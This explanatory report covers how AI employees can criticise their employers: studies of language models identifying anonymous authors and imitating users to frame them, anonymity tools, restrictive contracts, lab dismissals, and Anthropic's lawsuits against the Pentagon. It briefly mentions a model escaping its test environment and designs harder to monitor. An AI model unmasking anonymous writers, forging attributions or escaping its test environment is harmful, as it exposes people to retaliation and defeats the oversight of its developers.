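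*Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 1 December 2026) tested the ability on a much larger scale. Its main collection was 15,136 anonymous reviews that 3,342 researchers wrote for the 2020 International Conference on Machine Learning. Neither the reviews nor the reviewers' names had ever been public, so the models could not have memorised the answers. A co-author who had helped run the conference, and had ethical approval to use the reviews, gave each model one review at a time and asked who wrote it. The models had no web access, other writing samples or list of suspects.

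| Model | Reviews attributed to the right person |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 55.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 48.8% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 37.7% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 22.3% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.4% |

An employer would have a list of suspects. On a sample of 2,000 reviews, Fable's accuracy rose from 55% to 76% when the researchers gave it the conference's public list of reviewers. That list had 3,672 names, about as many as a large laboratory's directory might have. Some reviewers had opted out of the list, so no model could have scored above 84%.

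Language models are much better than people at identifying anonymous authors. *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review* (Gloire and Mitra, 2026) tested both on picking the author of an anonymised scientific text from a few plausible candidates. Human researchers chose correctly 11% of the time, and language models 42%.

The risk of being identified varies widely from person to person. Desai and colleagues asked Fable how well it knew each conference reviewer, based only on the reviewer's name. It correctly attributed none of the reviews by people it said it did not know, and 76% of those by people it said it knew well. Similarly, Fable named the Reddit account behind 2% of comments from users who had not posted in that forum over the previous year, but 69% of comments from users with more than 500 posts. A laboratory researcher with years of papers and forum posts is therefore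 much easier to identify than a colleague in finance who has never published. Neither study tested a model with access to an employer's internal emails and documents, which might make the colleague in finance identifiable too.

Longer texts are also easier to trace to their writers. Fable identified who wrote 14% of short stories under 500 words and 43% of those over 4,000. A one-sentence comment on a petition probably carries little risk from style alone, although it may contain a fact that helps identify the signer.

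An employer could easily rely too much on these guesses. On recent public writing, when Fable put its confidence at 25% or higher, it was right 87% of the time, even though it was choosing from everyone it knows of. But a company that acted on every such answer would accuse the wrong person about one time in eight. A malicious colleague could also use a model to forge evidence and frame someone. The researchers asked Opus 5.5 to imitate Reddit users, giving it only a username and a forum. For 45% of the accounts that it knew well and could identify from real comments, it then attributed at least one of its own imitations to the real user.

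Rewriting a text with AI partly hides who wrote it. Desai and colleagues had Gemini 4 Argon disguise the style of various texts while keeping their meaning. On a separate set of private reviews, the two models they tested became less accurate at identifying the writer, falling from about 41% to 15%. Famous writers gained much less protection. Opus 5.5 identified who wrote 32 of 34 stories by writers very familiar to the model, and about 27 after rewriting. Rewriting also keeps the content, which can be as revealing as the style. Fable identified 80% of reviewers who cited their own work, compared with 17% of the others. Whoever runs the AI service also receives the draft, and if the writer works for an AI company, that may be their employer.

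### Proving employment without giving a name

Cryptographic methods can verify signers while revealing less to the organisers. One is a ring signature, which proves that someone in a listed group signed a message without showing which member. Each member has a public key, which anyone can see, and a matching private key, which only the member holds. The signer combines their own private key with the other members' public keys, and the others don't need to agree or even know. An engineer could sign a warning as "one of these 200 employees", and readers could verify the signature themselves.

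Readers would still have to trust that the 200 keys belonged to real employees. This is the main practical obstacle, because few companies' staff have published suitable keys. *Today's ring signatures and related tools*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests using Nostr, a social network whose users hold their own keys. A tool called Nostringer can already make ring signatures from those keys, but it has not had a formal security audit, and whoever runs the servers that carry Nostr messages can see who posts and reads them. The post also links to a message that either its author or the whistleblower Edward Snowden must have signed. Nobody can prove which of them signed it, but everyone can guess, because a ring signature hides the signer only if the other members could plausibly have written the message.

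A variant called a linkable ring signature would have solved the February letter's problem with duplicate signatures. It attaches a tag that is the same each time a person signs but doesn't reveal who they are. Organisers could reject a second signature with the same tag without keeping any names.

Zero-knowledge proofs are another approach. They convince someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else, and the statement could be "I control an email address at this company". Lisa A. (2025), in *StealthNote*, describes an app that works this way:

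1. The employee writes a message and signs in to the app with a Google work account.
2. Google returns a digitally signed token containing the employee's name, their email address and a fingerprint of the message.
3. The employee's browser produces a proof that Google signed the token and that the token contains this fingerprint and an address at the company's domain.
4. The app publishes the message, the company's domain and the proof. The name and full address stay on the employee's device.

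Anyone can check the proof, so readers don't have to trust the app's operators, though they do have to trust Google's signature. The employee also has to trust Google, which handles the sign-in, and a company that manages its staff's Google accounts may be able to see that an employee used the app. For a Google employee, the sign-in provider is also the employer. The method works only at organisations that use Google accounts, and it proves control of an email address rather than a particular job, so it can't distinguish an intern from a chief scientist.

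Harvard's Applied Social Media Lab and Psst, a nonprofit that supports whistleblowers, have tried to verify employment without the employer noticing. In one of their prototypes, Trapp explains, the employee receives a randomly generated grocery list and sends it from their work account to their personal one. The company's mail server adds a cryptographic signature to outgoing messages. The employee uploads the message to the tool, which confirms that the signature is genuine and that the list matches the one they received. The employer's logs show only that someone emailed themselves a shopping list. However, the employee must trust the tool's operator with a message that contains their email address, and an employer that knew about the method could search for such messages.

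The Applied Social Media Lab's *Identity Verification and Collective Safety with Psst* describes another prototype, which proves, without collecting a person's name, that LinkedIn has verified their work email address. Former employees can also use it if they verified the address before leaving. The method relies on LinkedIn having checked the address properly.

None of the prominent letters by AI employees is known to have used any of these tools. The LessWrong post found ring signatures in use only in Monero, a cryptocurrency, and its author does not expect many Anthropic or OpenAI employees to join Nostr to make them possible. StealthNote is a working app, while the Harvard tools are prototypes, one of which has a public demonstration. A badge photo is much easier for everyone involved and requires trust in only a few people and services. But the organisers of the next letter could also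 offer a cryptographic proof for employees who don't want any organiser to know their name.

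## What can an employer do to someone who speaks out?

Once an employer knows or suspects who a critic is, it can use contracts, internal discipline, investigations and dismissal against them. Contracts take the least effort, because the employer can use them to silence people before they say anything.

### Contracts that outlast the job

In May 2024, the news site Vox obtained and published restrictive agreements that OpenAI had used with its staff, according to Whistleblowers Blog. The exit agreements contained a non-disparagement clause with no end date and barred departing employees from revealing that the clause existed. Employees who refused to sign, or who signed and later broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity.

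OpenAI had made employees' vested equity depend on signing a new agreement not to criticize the company, so those who refused stood to lose years of past pay. The employees who had stayed longest, and probably knew most, had the most to lose. Because OpenAI was a private company, employees also could not sell their equity on a stock exchange and had to wait for sales that the company arranged.

When Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign that spring, he risked losing nearly $2 million, which he said was at least 85% of his family's net worth.

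After the terms became public, Sam Altman wrote on X that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He said he had not known about the provision and was embarrassed by it. Vox then reported that company documents bearing his signature gave OpenAI similar powers. Within days OpenAI dropped the clause from its exit papers and told former employees that they would keep their vested equity whether or not they had signed. It also released them from the non-disparagement terms, unless the company had also promised not to criticise them.

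Former employees made use of the change. In August 2024, Kokotajlo and his former colleague William Saunders wrote to the sponsor of SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that OpenAI opposed. They said the company's complaints about the bill "do not seem in good faith", according to Fortune (2024). Four months earlier, a former employee who had signed the exit papers could have lost all their equity for writing that.

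Officials also wanted proof that OpenAI had changed its other agreements. Whistleblowers had filed a complaint that the company's severance, non-disclosure and employment agreements were illegally restrictive. Press Herald (2024) reported that Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, then asked Altman what OpenAI had changed so that staff could take concerns to federal regulators without penalty. In a separate letter published by Senator Schatz's office, senators noted that OpenAI required its suppliers to have strict policies against retaliation and asked whether OpenAI followed such policies itself.

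Google DeepMind's non-disparagement clause takes effect earlier, since many of its London employees had to agree to it to be hired, and it still binds them after they leave. Wilkins reports that dozens of them joined a staff discussion about the clause in 2026, and that some compared it to George Orwell's *1984*. The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks* adds that researchers petitioned their managers to remove the restriction.

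Sofia Liguori, a research engineer on a DeepMind team that looked for beneficial uses of AI, broke the clause. She resigned on 20 October 2026. She objected to Google's AI contract with the Pentagon and to Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion deal under which Google and Amazon provide cloud computing to Israel. Google says its work for Israel is not aimed at highly sensitive or classified military tasks. *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026) reports that Liguori had always been prepared for Google to dismiss her, but thought that "being sued by Google is different". Dismissal would have ended her salary, while a lawsuit from a company worth about $3.5 trillion could have cost her legal fees and damages that she had no way to estimate.

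In early November a Google executive told UK staff that the company would not enforce the clause against people who criticise Google after leaving. A spokesperson told the Washington Post that Google had "always encouraged an open dialogue about safety and responsibility". According to The A.V. Club, Google has begun leaving the clause out of new contracts but has not changed existing ones.

Google's assurance covers only people who have left, so current employees with old contracts gain the least from it. Even for former employees, it only states what Google intends to do, and a signed release would be harder to withdraw. One DeepMind employee told the Post that if the clause is unenforceable, its purpose must be "to basically intimidate people". Lawyers may also have copied a standard term without anyone at Google thinking hard about it. Either way, an employee who can't afford to test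 the clause in court has reason to obey it.

Google's clause would still have been harder to use than OpenAI's. Google would have had to publicly sue a former employee for criticism and persuade a court, while OpenAI could have cancelled a former employee's equity itself and left them to sue.

### Discipline inside the company

Liguori had first tried to persuade her colleagues. She returned from maternity leave in August 2025 and wrote to her team to ask how they could work on "AI for good" without discussing Project Nimbus. A senior manager refused her request to raise it at a team meeting. She then posted news articles in internal channels. By her account, Google deleted the ones containing the word "genocide", citing a policy against "aggressive language".

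Employers have an ordinary interest in keeping work channels civil. Deleting a link is a mild penalty, but it keeps colleagues who privately agree from learning that others share their view.

Companies also control what their researchers may publish. Kokotajlo told Fortune about a "chilling effect" on OpenAI staff who wanted to publish research on AI risks. A chilling effect occurs when people who haven't been punished stay silent because they have seen others punished or expect to be punished themselves. It is hard to measure because a researcher who expects a refusal may never write the paper.

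Google reacted much more strongly to a physical protest. On 16 April 2024, employees who opposed Project Nimbus occupied parts of its offices in New York and Sunnyvale, California, including the office of the head of Google Cloud. They stayed for hours, and police arrested nine of them. Google dismissed 28 employees the next day and more the following week. No Tech for Apartheid, the campaign behind the protest, said about 50 were dismissed in total.

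Google said that the protesters had kept colleagues from working and entering parts of the buildings, and that it had confirmed the involvement of everyone it dismissed. The campaign replied that some of those dismissed had only been bystanders. Dismissed workers complained to the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that hears disputes about workers' right to act together.

The sit-ins gave Google a reason to dismiss people that did not depend on their opinions, so the dismissals are weak evidence of what happens to someone who only signs a letter. In April 2026, Liguori and more than 600 colleagues petitioned Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, against the Pentagon contract. The petition failed, but Liguori kept her job until she resigned nearly six months later.

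### Leak investigations

After a leak, a company can search its own email, messaging and document logs to find out who had the information and whom they contacted. It may also ask to see an employee's personal phone. An at-will employee can usually refuse, but the company can usually fire them for it.

The Information's *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking* reported in April 2024 that OpenAI had dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov. Aschenbrenner had worked on the Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems more capable than people. Izmailov worked on AI reasoning and had spent time on safety. The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks* describes Aschenbrenner as an ally of Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist who had taken part in a failed attempt to remove Altman five months earlier. The dismissals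 followed an internal investigation, but it was not clear what OpenAI believed the two men had leaked, according to Silicon UK.

Aschenbrenner gave his version in June 2024, which thezvi, in *OpenAI #8*, summarises as a sequence of events:

1. He refused to sign the staff letter that called on the board to resign after it removed Altman.
2. He wrote a memo criticising OpenAI's cybersecurity, and the company did not respond.
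3. After a major security incident, he shared the memo with the board, and OpenAI reprimanded him.
4. OpenAI went looking for a reason to dismiss him.
5. It dismissed him for a leak that, he says, contained nothing secret and was normal practice at the company.

He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the supposed leak was a brainstorming document about safety, which he had sent to three outside researchers for comment after removing sensitive details. He also said OpenAI had told him that the security memo was why it was dismissing him instead of giving him a warning.

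thezvi cautioned that this was only Aschenbrenner's side, and noted that OpenAI had not responded after more than a week. The company later told the New York Times that the concerns he had raised did not lead to his dismissal. Izmailov's case fits OpenAI's explanation a little better, since he lost his job after the same investigation and is not known to have sent the board any such memo.

### The dismissals of October 2026

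OpenAI had asked METR to investigate the Hugging Face breach of July 2026. Tomek Korbak was METR's technical contact at OpenAI, and Mikita Balesni also worked on the investigation. Jasmine Wang helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

On 1 October, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers. According to Sinkewicz (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*, they had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. OpenAI said they had mishandled sensitive information "outside established company procedures".

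*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) quotes Korbak's post about his dismissal. He wrote that OpenAI's head of safety called him to a meeting and said the company no longer trusted him. A security guard then took his badge and walked him out of the building. Korbak said OpenAI told him only orally that the reason was how he had communicated with METR, and he wrote that talking to METR was his job.

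A more specific account emerged later that month. OpenAI had reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found that their chats with Ryan Greenblatt on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, used disappearing messages. Greenblatt was then a researcher at Redwood Research, an independent AI safety group (Constantin, *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*, 2026). According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), the company suspected a leak of model designs.

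Using disappearing messages is weak evidence of a leak. The setting deletes messages after a chosen time, which is useful both to someone passing on secrets and to someone worried about a stolen phone. Once the messages are gone, neither the company nor the researchers can show whether they contained secrets.

Korbak and colleagues answered the accusations and rumours in their letter of 8 October to OpenAI's oversight bodies. The table lists their replies and what Korbak and Wang posted about the reasons OpenAI had given them.

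| Accusation or rumour | The researchers' reply |
|---|---|
| They gave The Information its story about model designs that would be harder to monitor. | They were not the source and do not know who was. |
| Korbak communicated improperly with METR. | The investigation had no precedent, and OpenAI was writing its policies as the work went on. He made every effort to follow them as they then stood. |
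| Balesni shared information outside the company. | He was working on a commitment between companies to keep AI systems monitorable. Board members and senior executives knew about it. He checked with his managers and removed sensitive details before sharing anything. |
| Wang read an executive's email. | She had permission to access the account for recruiting, and later asked the IT department to remove it. The department failed to do so, and the two inboxes appeared as one. She opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes. |
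| They shared a memo meant for the board. | OpenAI never raised this with them, and they believe it rests on a mistaken assumption. |

OpenAI said the next day that its investigation had found "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the three had disclosed, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI denies firing researchers over AI safety warnings* (2026). The company denied firing them over safety concerns or for speaking out, and said that it does not dismiss anyone for raising concerns. It also praised the researchers' "willingness to speak up and challenge ideas". ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) notes that the company did not give more detail about what they had done. OpenAI told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct with several violations, and did not connect the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident.

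The two sides disagree most clearly about Korbak, who says that his communication with METR was the reason OpenAI gave him. Their accounts of Balesni could both be largely true. He says he removed sensitive details from material before sharing it, so he did share some material and relied partly on his own judgement of what was sensitive. OpenAI may have judged that differently. The researchers' broader statement that they never gave confidential information to anyone outside the company is uncertain for the same reason.

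Wang's explanation should be the easiest to check, because her requests to the IT department and her message to the executive would probably have left records. But OpenAI holds those records. The company may have good reasons to keep its evidence private, such as the risk of a lawsuit or of revealing the designs it wanted to protect, but outsiders have only its word that a more serious breach occurred.

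On 29 October, twenty House Democrats led by Greg Casar of Texas wrote to Altman asking for more information. They called the three researchers "apparent whistleblowers" and asked him to answer 11 sets of questions by 13 November. The lawmakers wanted to know what the researchers had shared, with whom, and why that justified dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups or oversight bodies, and asked it to promise not to dismiss people who share safety information.

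The lawmakers also cited a New York Times report that two other employees had warned executives, months before the Hugging Face breach, that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives reportedly answered that the tests had to move fast so the models could ship on time.

OpenAI is not known to have replied publicly to the October letter by early December. It had no legal duty to reply, because only a subpoena, not a letter from members of Congress, can compel an answer. OpenAI did answer an August letter from Representative Casar and dozens of other members, but Casar publicly called the response "insufficient".

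Both Republicans and Democrats were concerned about retaliation at OpenAI. After the Hugging Face breach, Republican state attorneys general had demanded that no OpenAI staff face "any adverse action" for protected whistleblowing, according to Fox Business' *GOP AGs warn OpenAI's Altman to preserve records*. Whether the three researchers' conduct would be protected depends on the statute and on facts still in dispute.

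Wang thought the lesson for her former colleagues was that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups "could be next, without being told why". Even if OpenAI acted in good faith and the three did commit a serious breach, colleagues who cannot find out what it was do not know which of their own conversations might get them fired.

### Why the motive is hard to prove

The reason a company gives for a dismissal can also be unrelated to confidential information. CNN (2026) reported in February, citing the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, one of its top safety executives, after she opposed an "adult mode" that would allow pornographic content on ChatGPT. The company accused her of sex discrimination against a male colleague, an allegation she called "absolutely false", according to KFGO. The timing is consistent with retaliation, but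 also with the company receiving a complaint about an executive who happened to oppose a product. Evidence that would settle the matter, such as the complaint and the interviews about it, would normally be in confidential personnel files.

At-will employment allows unfair dismissals, so a dismissed critic generally has to show that the company fired them for something the law protects. The amount of evidence required depends on the statute.

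Punishing an employee for a real breach of policy can still be retaliation. Suppose that 400 employees of a laboratory break an information rule in one year, for example by discussing an unpublished draft with a friend elsewhere, and that 20 of them are known critics of the company. The company dismisses four of the 20 critics and four of the other 380 employees for breaking the rule.

| | Broke the rule | Dismissed | Share dismissed |
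|---|---|---|---|
| Known critics | 20 | 4 | 20% |
| Everyone else | 380 | 4 | About 1% |

All eight people broke the rule, so the company's stated reason is true in every case. Yet a critic who broke it was about 19 times as likely to lose their job as a non-critic who broke it. A lawyer for one of the critics would want to show the court these figures, but would first have to learn about the 392 people who broke the rule and kept their jobs. The company itself may never have noticed that most of them broke it.

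Even complete figures would leave some doubt. Critics who work on safety may talk to outsiders more often, or about more sensitive projects, so their breaches may be more serious on average. A court would need to compare these critics with people who committed similar breaches.

An employer can also hide its motive in its choice of whom to investigate. If a large share of staff have broken some rule, a company that searches one person's messages will often find something. Aschenbrenner alleges that OpenAI did this to him. An investigation that starts with a leak and follows the evidence to a critic is easier to defend than one that starts with the critic, but outsiders may not be able to tell which happened, since both end with a critic who broke a rule.

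Safety researchers have a further difficulty, because the work that exposes them to suspicion may be part of their job. A factory worker who reports a faulty machine and is then dismissed for lateness can argue that the report and the lateness are unrelated. Korbak's job was to discuss a sensitive incident with an outside evaluator, and he says OpenAI's reason was how he did it. A court would have to decide which exchanges OpenAI had authorised, under policies that he says were still changing.

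Timing, written remarks and changes in the employer's explanation can all help a worker's case. Korbak and news reports have given several versions of why OpenAI dismissed the three researchers, involving METR, another safety group and model designs. But OpenAI's own public explanation has stayed much the same since 1 October, and it is so general that later evidence could hardly contradict it. If the company gave its reasons only orally, the researchers will also find it harder to prove that those reasons changed.

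### Why laboratories need secrecy

AI companies have serious reasons to investigate leaks. A method that makes training cheaper or a model more capable may give a company an advantage only until its rivals learn about it. The central idea may fit in a few sentences, so locks and passwords aren't enough, and the company has to rely on the people who know it not to repeat it. US law protects a trade secret only if its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret, so a company that ignores leaks may find it harder to sue a competitor later.

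Some information could also be dangerous if the wrong people got it. A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and someone who stole them could run the model without the company's safeguards. Details of how a model escaped from its test environment could help others repeat the attack before engineers fix the weakness. A well-meaning researcher might send such details to a trustworthy colleague elsewhere without knowing how secure that colleague's phone is.

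Fear of espionage has made companies more suspicious. Shortly before OpenAI dismissed the three researchers, authorities arrested a Saudi engineer at the company whom they accuse of bugging an executive meeting room, according to Free Press Journal. The accusation is unproven, and no public evidence connects the researchers to the case. But a security team that had just dealt with a suspected spy would naturally be more alarmed by disappearing messages to an outsider. Lawmakers have asked for this kind of vigilance. In 2024, the letter in which senators questioned OpenAI about retaliation also asked how it would stop foreign adversaries from stealing its models and research.

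Critics of the laboratories often share these worries. Aschenbrenner complained in his memo that OpenAI's security was too weak, and even "A Right to Warn" made an exception for trade secrets. Outside testing also depends on confidentiality, because a company that expects evaluators to reveal its designs has good reason to show them less.

The harder problem is that evidence of danger is often also a valuable secret. If a new design makes a model harder to monitor, an employee can hardly explain the risk to an outside expert without describing part of the design. If a rule forbids any such discussion, only the company's own staff can judge whether the risk is acceptable. But if every researcher is free to decide what to share, a single misjudgement could give the design to a competitor or a foreign government.

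A company can reduce this conflict by deciding in advance which outside experts staff may consult, what they may tell them and who must approve it. Korbak, Wang and Balesni asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with external safety organisations. OpenAI said after the dismissals that it was finalising contracts with outside safety assessors. Clear written rules would also help the company, because an employee dismissed after ignoring them would find it much harder to blame the dismissal on their opinions.

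## What happened when an AI company publicly opposed the US government?

In February 2026, Anthropic publicly refused to let the US military use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The next day, President Donald Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he was designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued in two courts. A judge in California ruled in August that the government had illegally punished the company for its speech. A month later, appeals judges in Washington, D.C. ruled that the Pentagon had acted because of a contract dispute, and they let the department keep Claude out of its systems.

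### Two refusals

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The fullest account of the dispute is in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin set out facts that both sides mostly accepted. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

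Anthropic's terms for military customers were already looser than its commercial ones. They allowed offensive cyber operations, for example, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude and had no technical way to enforce the limits.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, asked for a new contract term allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept those on surveillance and lethal autonomous warfare. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Under Secretary Emil Michael that lawmakers had not anticipated the surveillance AI makes possible, and that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

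Both sides argued in public as well. In January, Amodei published a long essay that warned of "AI-enabled totalitarianism", and Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every AI contract. At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" but gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. If it refused, he said, the Pentagon would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the whole government. Or the Pentagon might use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law, to force Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because together they imply that the company is both a danger to national security and essential to it.

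Amodei published his answer on 26 February. He accepted that the military, not private companies, makes military decisions, but wrote that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide the access the Pentagon wanted.

### The government's response

Trump replied on social media the following afternoon, calling the people at Anthropic "Leftwing nut jobs". He gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase out the company's products and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if it did not help with the phase-out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and added that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Taken literally, his statement would have stopped an aircraft maker with military contracts from using Claude to answer customers' emails.

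The formal paperwork came afterwards. Michael wrote a four-page memo explaining the designation on 2 March, Hegseth signed the designation on 3 March, and Anthropic received it on 4 March. That same morning, Michael emailed Amodei about the wording of a new contract and said he thought the two sides were "very close".

Several agencies, including the Treasury, dropped Claude within days. More than 100 business customers told Anthropic they were worried about being associated with it, and one partner switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that if all the measures stood, it would lose between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients, and several billion dollars of total revenue in 2026. A judge suspended most of the measures before anyone could test this forecast.

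### Two lawsuits

Anthropic filed two cases on 9 March because the Pentagon had relied on two statutes. One is an older procurement law that lets the Defense Secretary exclude a supplier from national security systems, and Anthropic challenged its use in the California court. The other is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, and challenges under that law go straight to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington.

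Lin issued a preliminary injunction on 26 March, suspending the measures before her while the case continued. On 8 April, a three-judge D.C. Circuit panel refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 law. According to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having courts manage how the Pentagon obtains AI during an active military conflict.

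| | California district court | D.C. Circuit panel |
|---|---|---|
| Measures under review | Trump's government-wide ban, Hegseth's order to contractors, and the designation under the older law | The designation under the 2018 law |
| Decision while the case continued | Suspended the measures, 26 March | Left the designation in force, 8 April |
| Final ruling | For Anthropic on most claims, 27 August | For the Pentagon by 2 to 1, 25 September |
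| Did the First Amendment protect Anthropic's speech? | Yes | Yes |
| Was the government's action serious enough to count? | Yes | Yes |
| Did the speech cause the action? | Yes | No |

Together, the two rulings leave narrower restrictions than Trump and Hegseth announced. The D.C. decision allows the Pentagon to stop using Claude and to bar contractors from using it for Pentagon work, as Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) explains. Lin's judgment blocks the wider bans and, according to MeriTalk, also covers orders by eight other agencies to stop using Anthropic's products.

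Neither case is necessarily over. On 13 October, Anthropic asked all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear its case, and they had not decided by 20 November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects them to grant the request because in three major cases since 2018 the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive branch, but three cases are weak evidence for a forecast.

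The government had appealed the March injunction in California, but both sides asked the appeals court there to wait for the D.C. ruling. On the day of the August judgment, the Daily Journal could not reach the Justice Department to ask whether it would appeal that judgment too (*Judge rules Trump administration illegally punished Anthropic over AI safety refusals*, 2026).

Winning in court may not bring the Pentagon back as a customer. Michael said in June that the Pentagon had completed about two-thirds of its move from Anthropic to other suppliers, including OpenAI and Google, MeriTalk reported. Lin's judgment allows the Pentagon to finish that move as long as it does so lawfully.

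### Was it retaliation?

Anyone who sues the government for First Amendment retaliation must prove that the Constitution protected their speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary speaker, and that the speech caused the response. To prove causation in the California court, they only have to show that the speech was a substantial motivating factor. The government can still win by proving that it would have done the same thing without the speech.

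Anthropic had the least trouble showing that its speech was protected. Government lawyers argued that the dispute was about a contract and involved no speech. Lin disagreed, because the Supreme Court has held that contract negotiations can raise matters of great public concern. The D.C. majority also held that the First Amendment protects Anthropic's advocacy about the safe use of AI.

Both courts also found the government's response serious enough to deter a person of "ordinary firmness" from speaking. Because that is the legal test, Anthropic could meet it without falling silent itself. The D.C. majority thought exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain was plainly sufficient, and the government did not contest the point in California.

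The courts split on causation. Michael's memo was the main evidence, because in it he explained how Anthropic had gone from a difficult negotiating partner to a national security threat. He gave these reasons:

- Anthropic insisted on terms that would limit the military more than the law does.
- It asked for an approval role in operational decisions.
- It used the talks for public relations and acted in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press".
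- Its leaders questioned the use of their technology during active military operations.

Lin treated the complaint about the press as direct evidence that speech had motivated the designation. She found little support for the claims about Anthropic's operations. Michael later explained that the "approval role" referred to Anthropic's offer to consider exceptions to its limits if officials called. The questioning came from one unnamed executive, in a comment to a software supplier, and Amodei had already told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use.

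In the order, Lin also relied on the timing of events. Nobody at the Pentagon had mentioned a supply-chain risk until the dispute became public, and Trump and Hegseth announced the punishment before the formal review had begun. In his post, Hegseth attacked Anthropic's "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric". Lin concluded that the government wanted to make a public example of the company.

The extract in Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) shows that the D.C. majority, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, drew the opposite conclusion from the timing. Anthropic had called for limits on AI since its founding, but the Pentagon gave it a contract in 2025 and kept negotiating after Amodei's January essay. The Pentagon acted only when Anthropic finally refused the clause. The judges thought that even Hegseth's insulting post was about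 access to the models.

The timing can't show whether the Pentagon was reacting to Amodei's refusal of the clause or his criticism of its demand, because he made both in the same public statement. *Of Free Speech Claims and Supply Chain Risks* (Calvert, 2026) describes Anthropic as claiming it was punished for "publicly expressing—and sticking to" its concerns. The D.C. majority separated expressing the concerns from sticking to them, and held that the Pentagon had objected only to the latter.

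Some of the evidence supports that view. Anthropic criticised military uses of AI for weeks during negotiations and was not punished. Hegseth's ultimatum required the company to sign the clause, not to stop talking. But government lawyers later weakened this argument by saying that Anthropic might secretly alter its models whatever the contract said. Lin took this as a concession that signing would not have saved the company.

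Nobody knows how the Pentagon would have treated a company that refused quietly. That uncertainty hurt the government in the California case, where it had to prove that it would have acted the same way even if Anthropic had refused quietly. In the D.C. case, Anthropic had to prove that its speech caused the government's actions.

The courts also reviewed different measures. A contract dispute can explain why the Pentagon removed Claude from its own systems, but it does much less to explain a ban at agencies with no military role or an order that contractors cut all ties with Anthropic. The D.C. judges reviewed only the Pentagon's exclusion, so the rulings conflict less than they appear to. They still disagree because Lin found that the similar exclusion under the older law was also retaliation.

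### Notice and the limits of the statutes

Anthropic also won in California on Fifth Amendment due process grounds. Before the government labels a US company a security risk and bars it from federal work, it must normally tell the company why and let it respond. Anthropic learned the factual basis for its designation only after it sued.

An earlier reply from Anthropic could have corrected a basic mistake in Michael's memo, which warned that the company could disable or alter Claude in the middle of a military operation. Anthropic presented evidence, which the government did not rebut, that a deployed model does not change and that the company cannot access it. The Pentagon and its cloud providers also test every new version before use. Government lawyers stopped relying on the memo's warning.

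Lin also found several violations of the older procurement law. Congress wrote it to address the risk of an "adversary" sabotaging or subverting a military system, and she held that openly insisting on contract terms is not sabotage. The law also requires the Pentagon to tell Congress which milder measures it considered, but the identical letters Hegseth sent to six committees didn't discuss any. Government lawyers conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth to ban contractors from all business with Anthropic.

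The D.C. majority accepted a broader reading of the 2018 law and found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that Claude posed a risk the law covers. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought the law did not authorise the exclusion, so she did not need to decide the First Amendment claim. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress had described the threats it had in mind.

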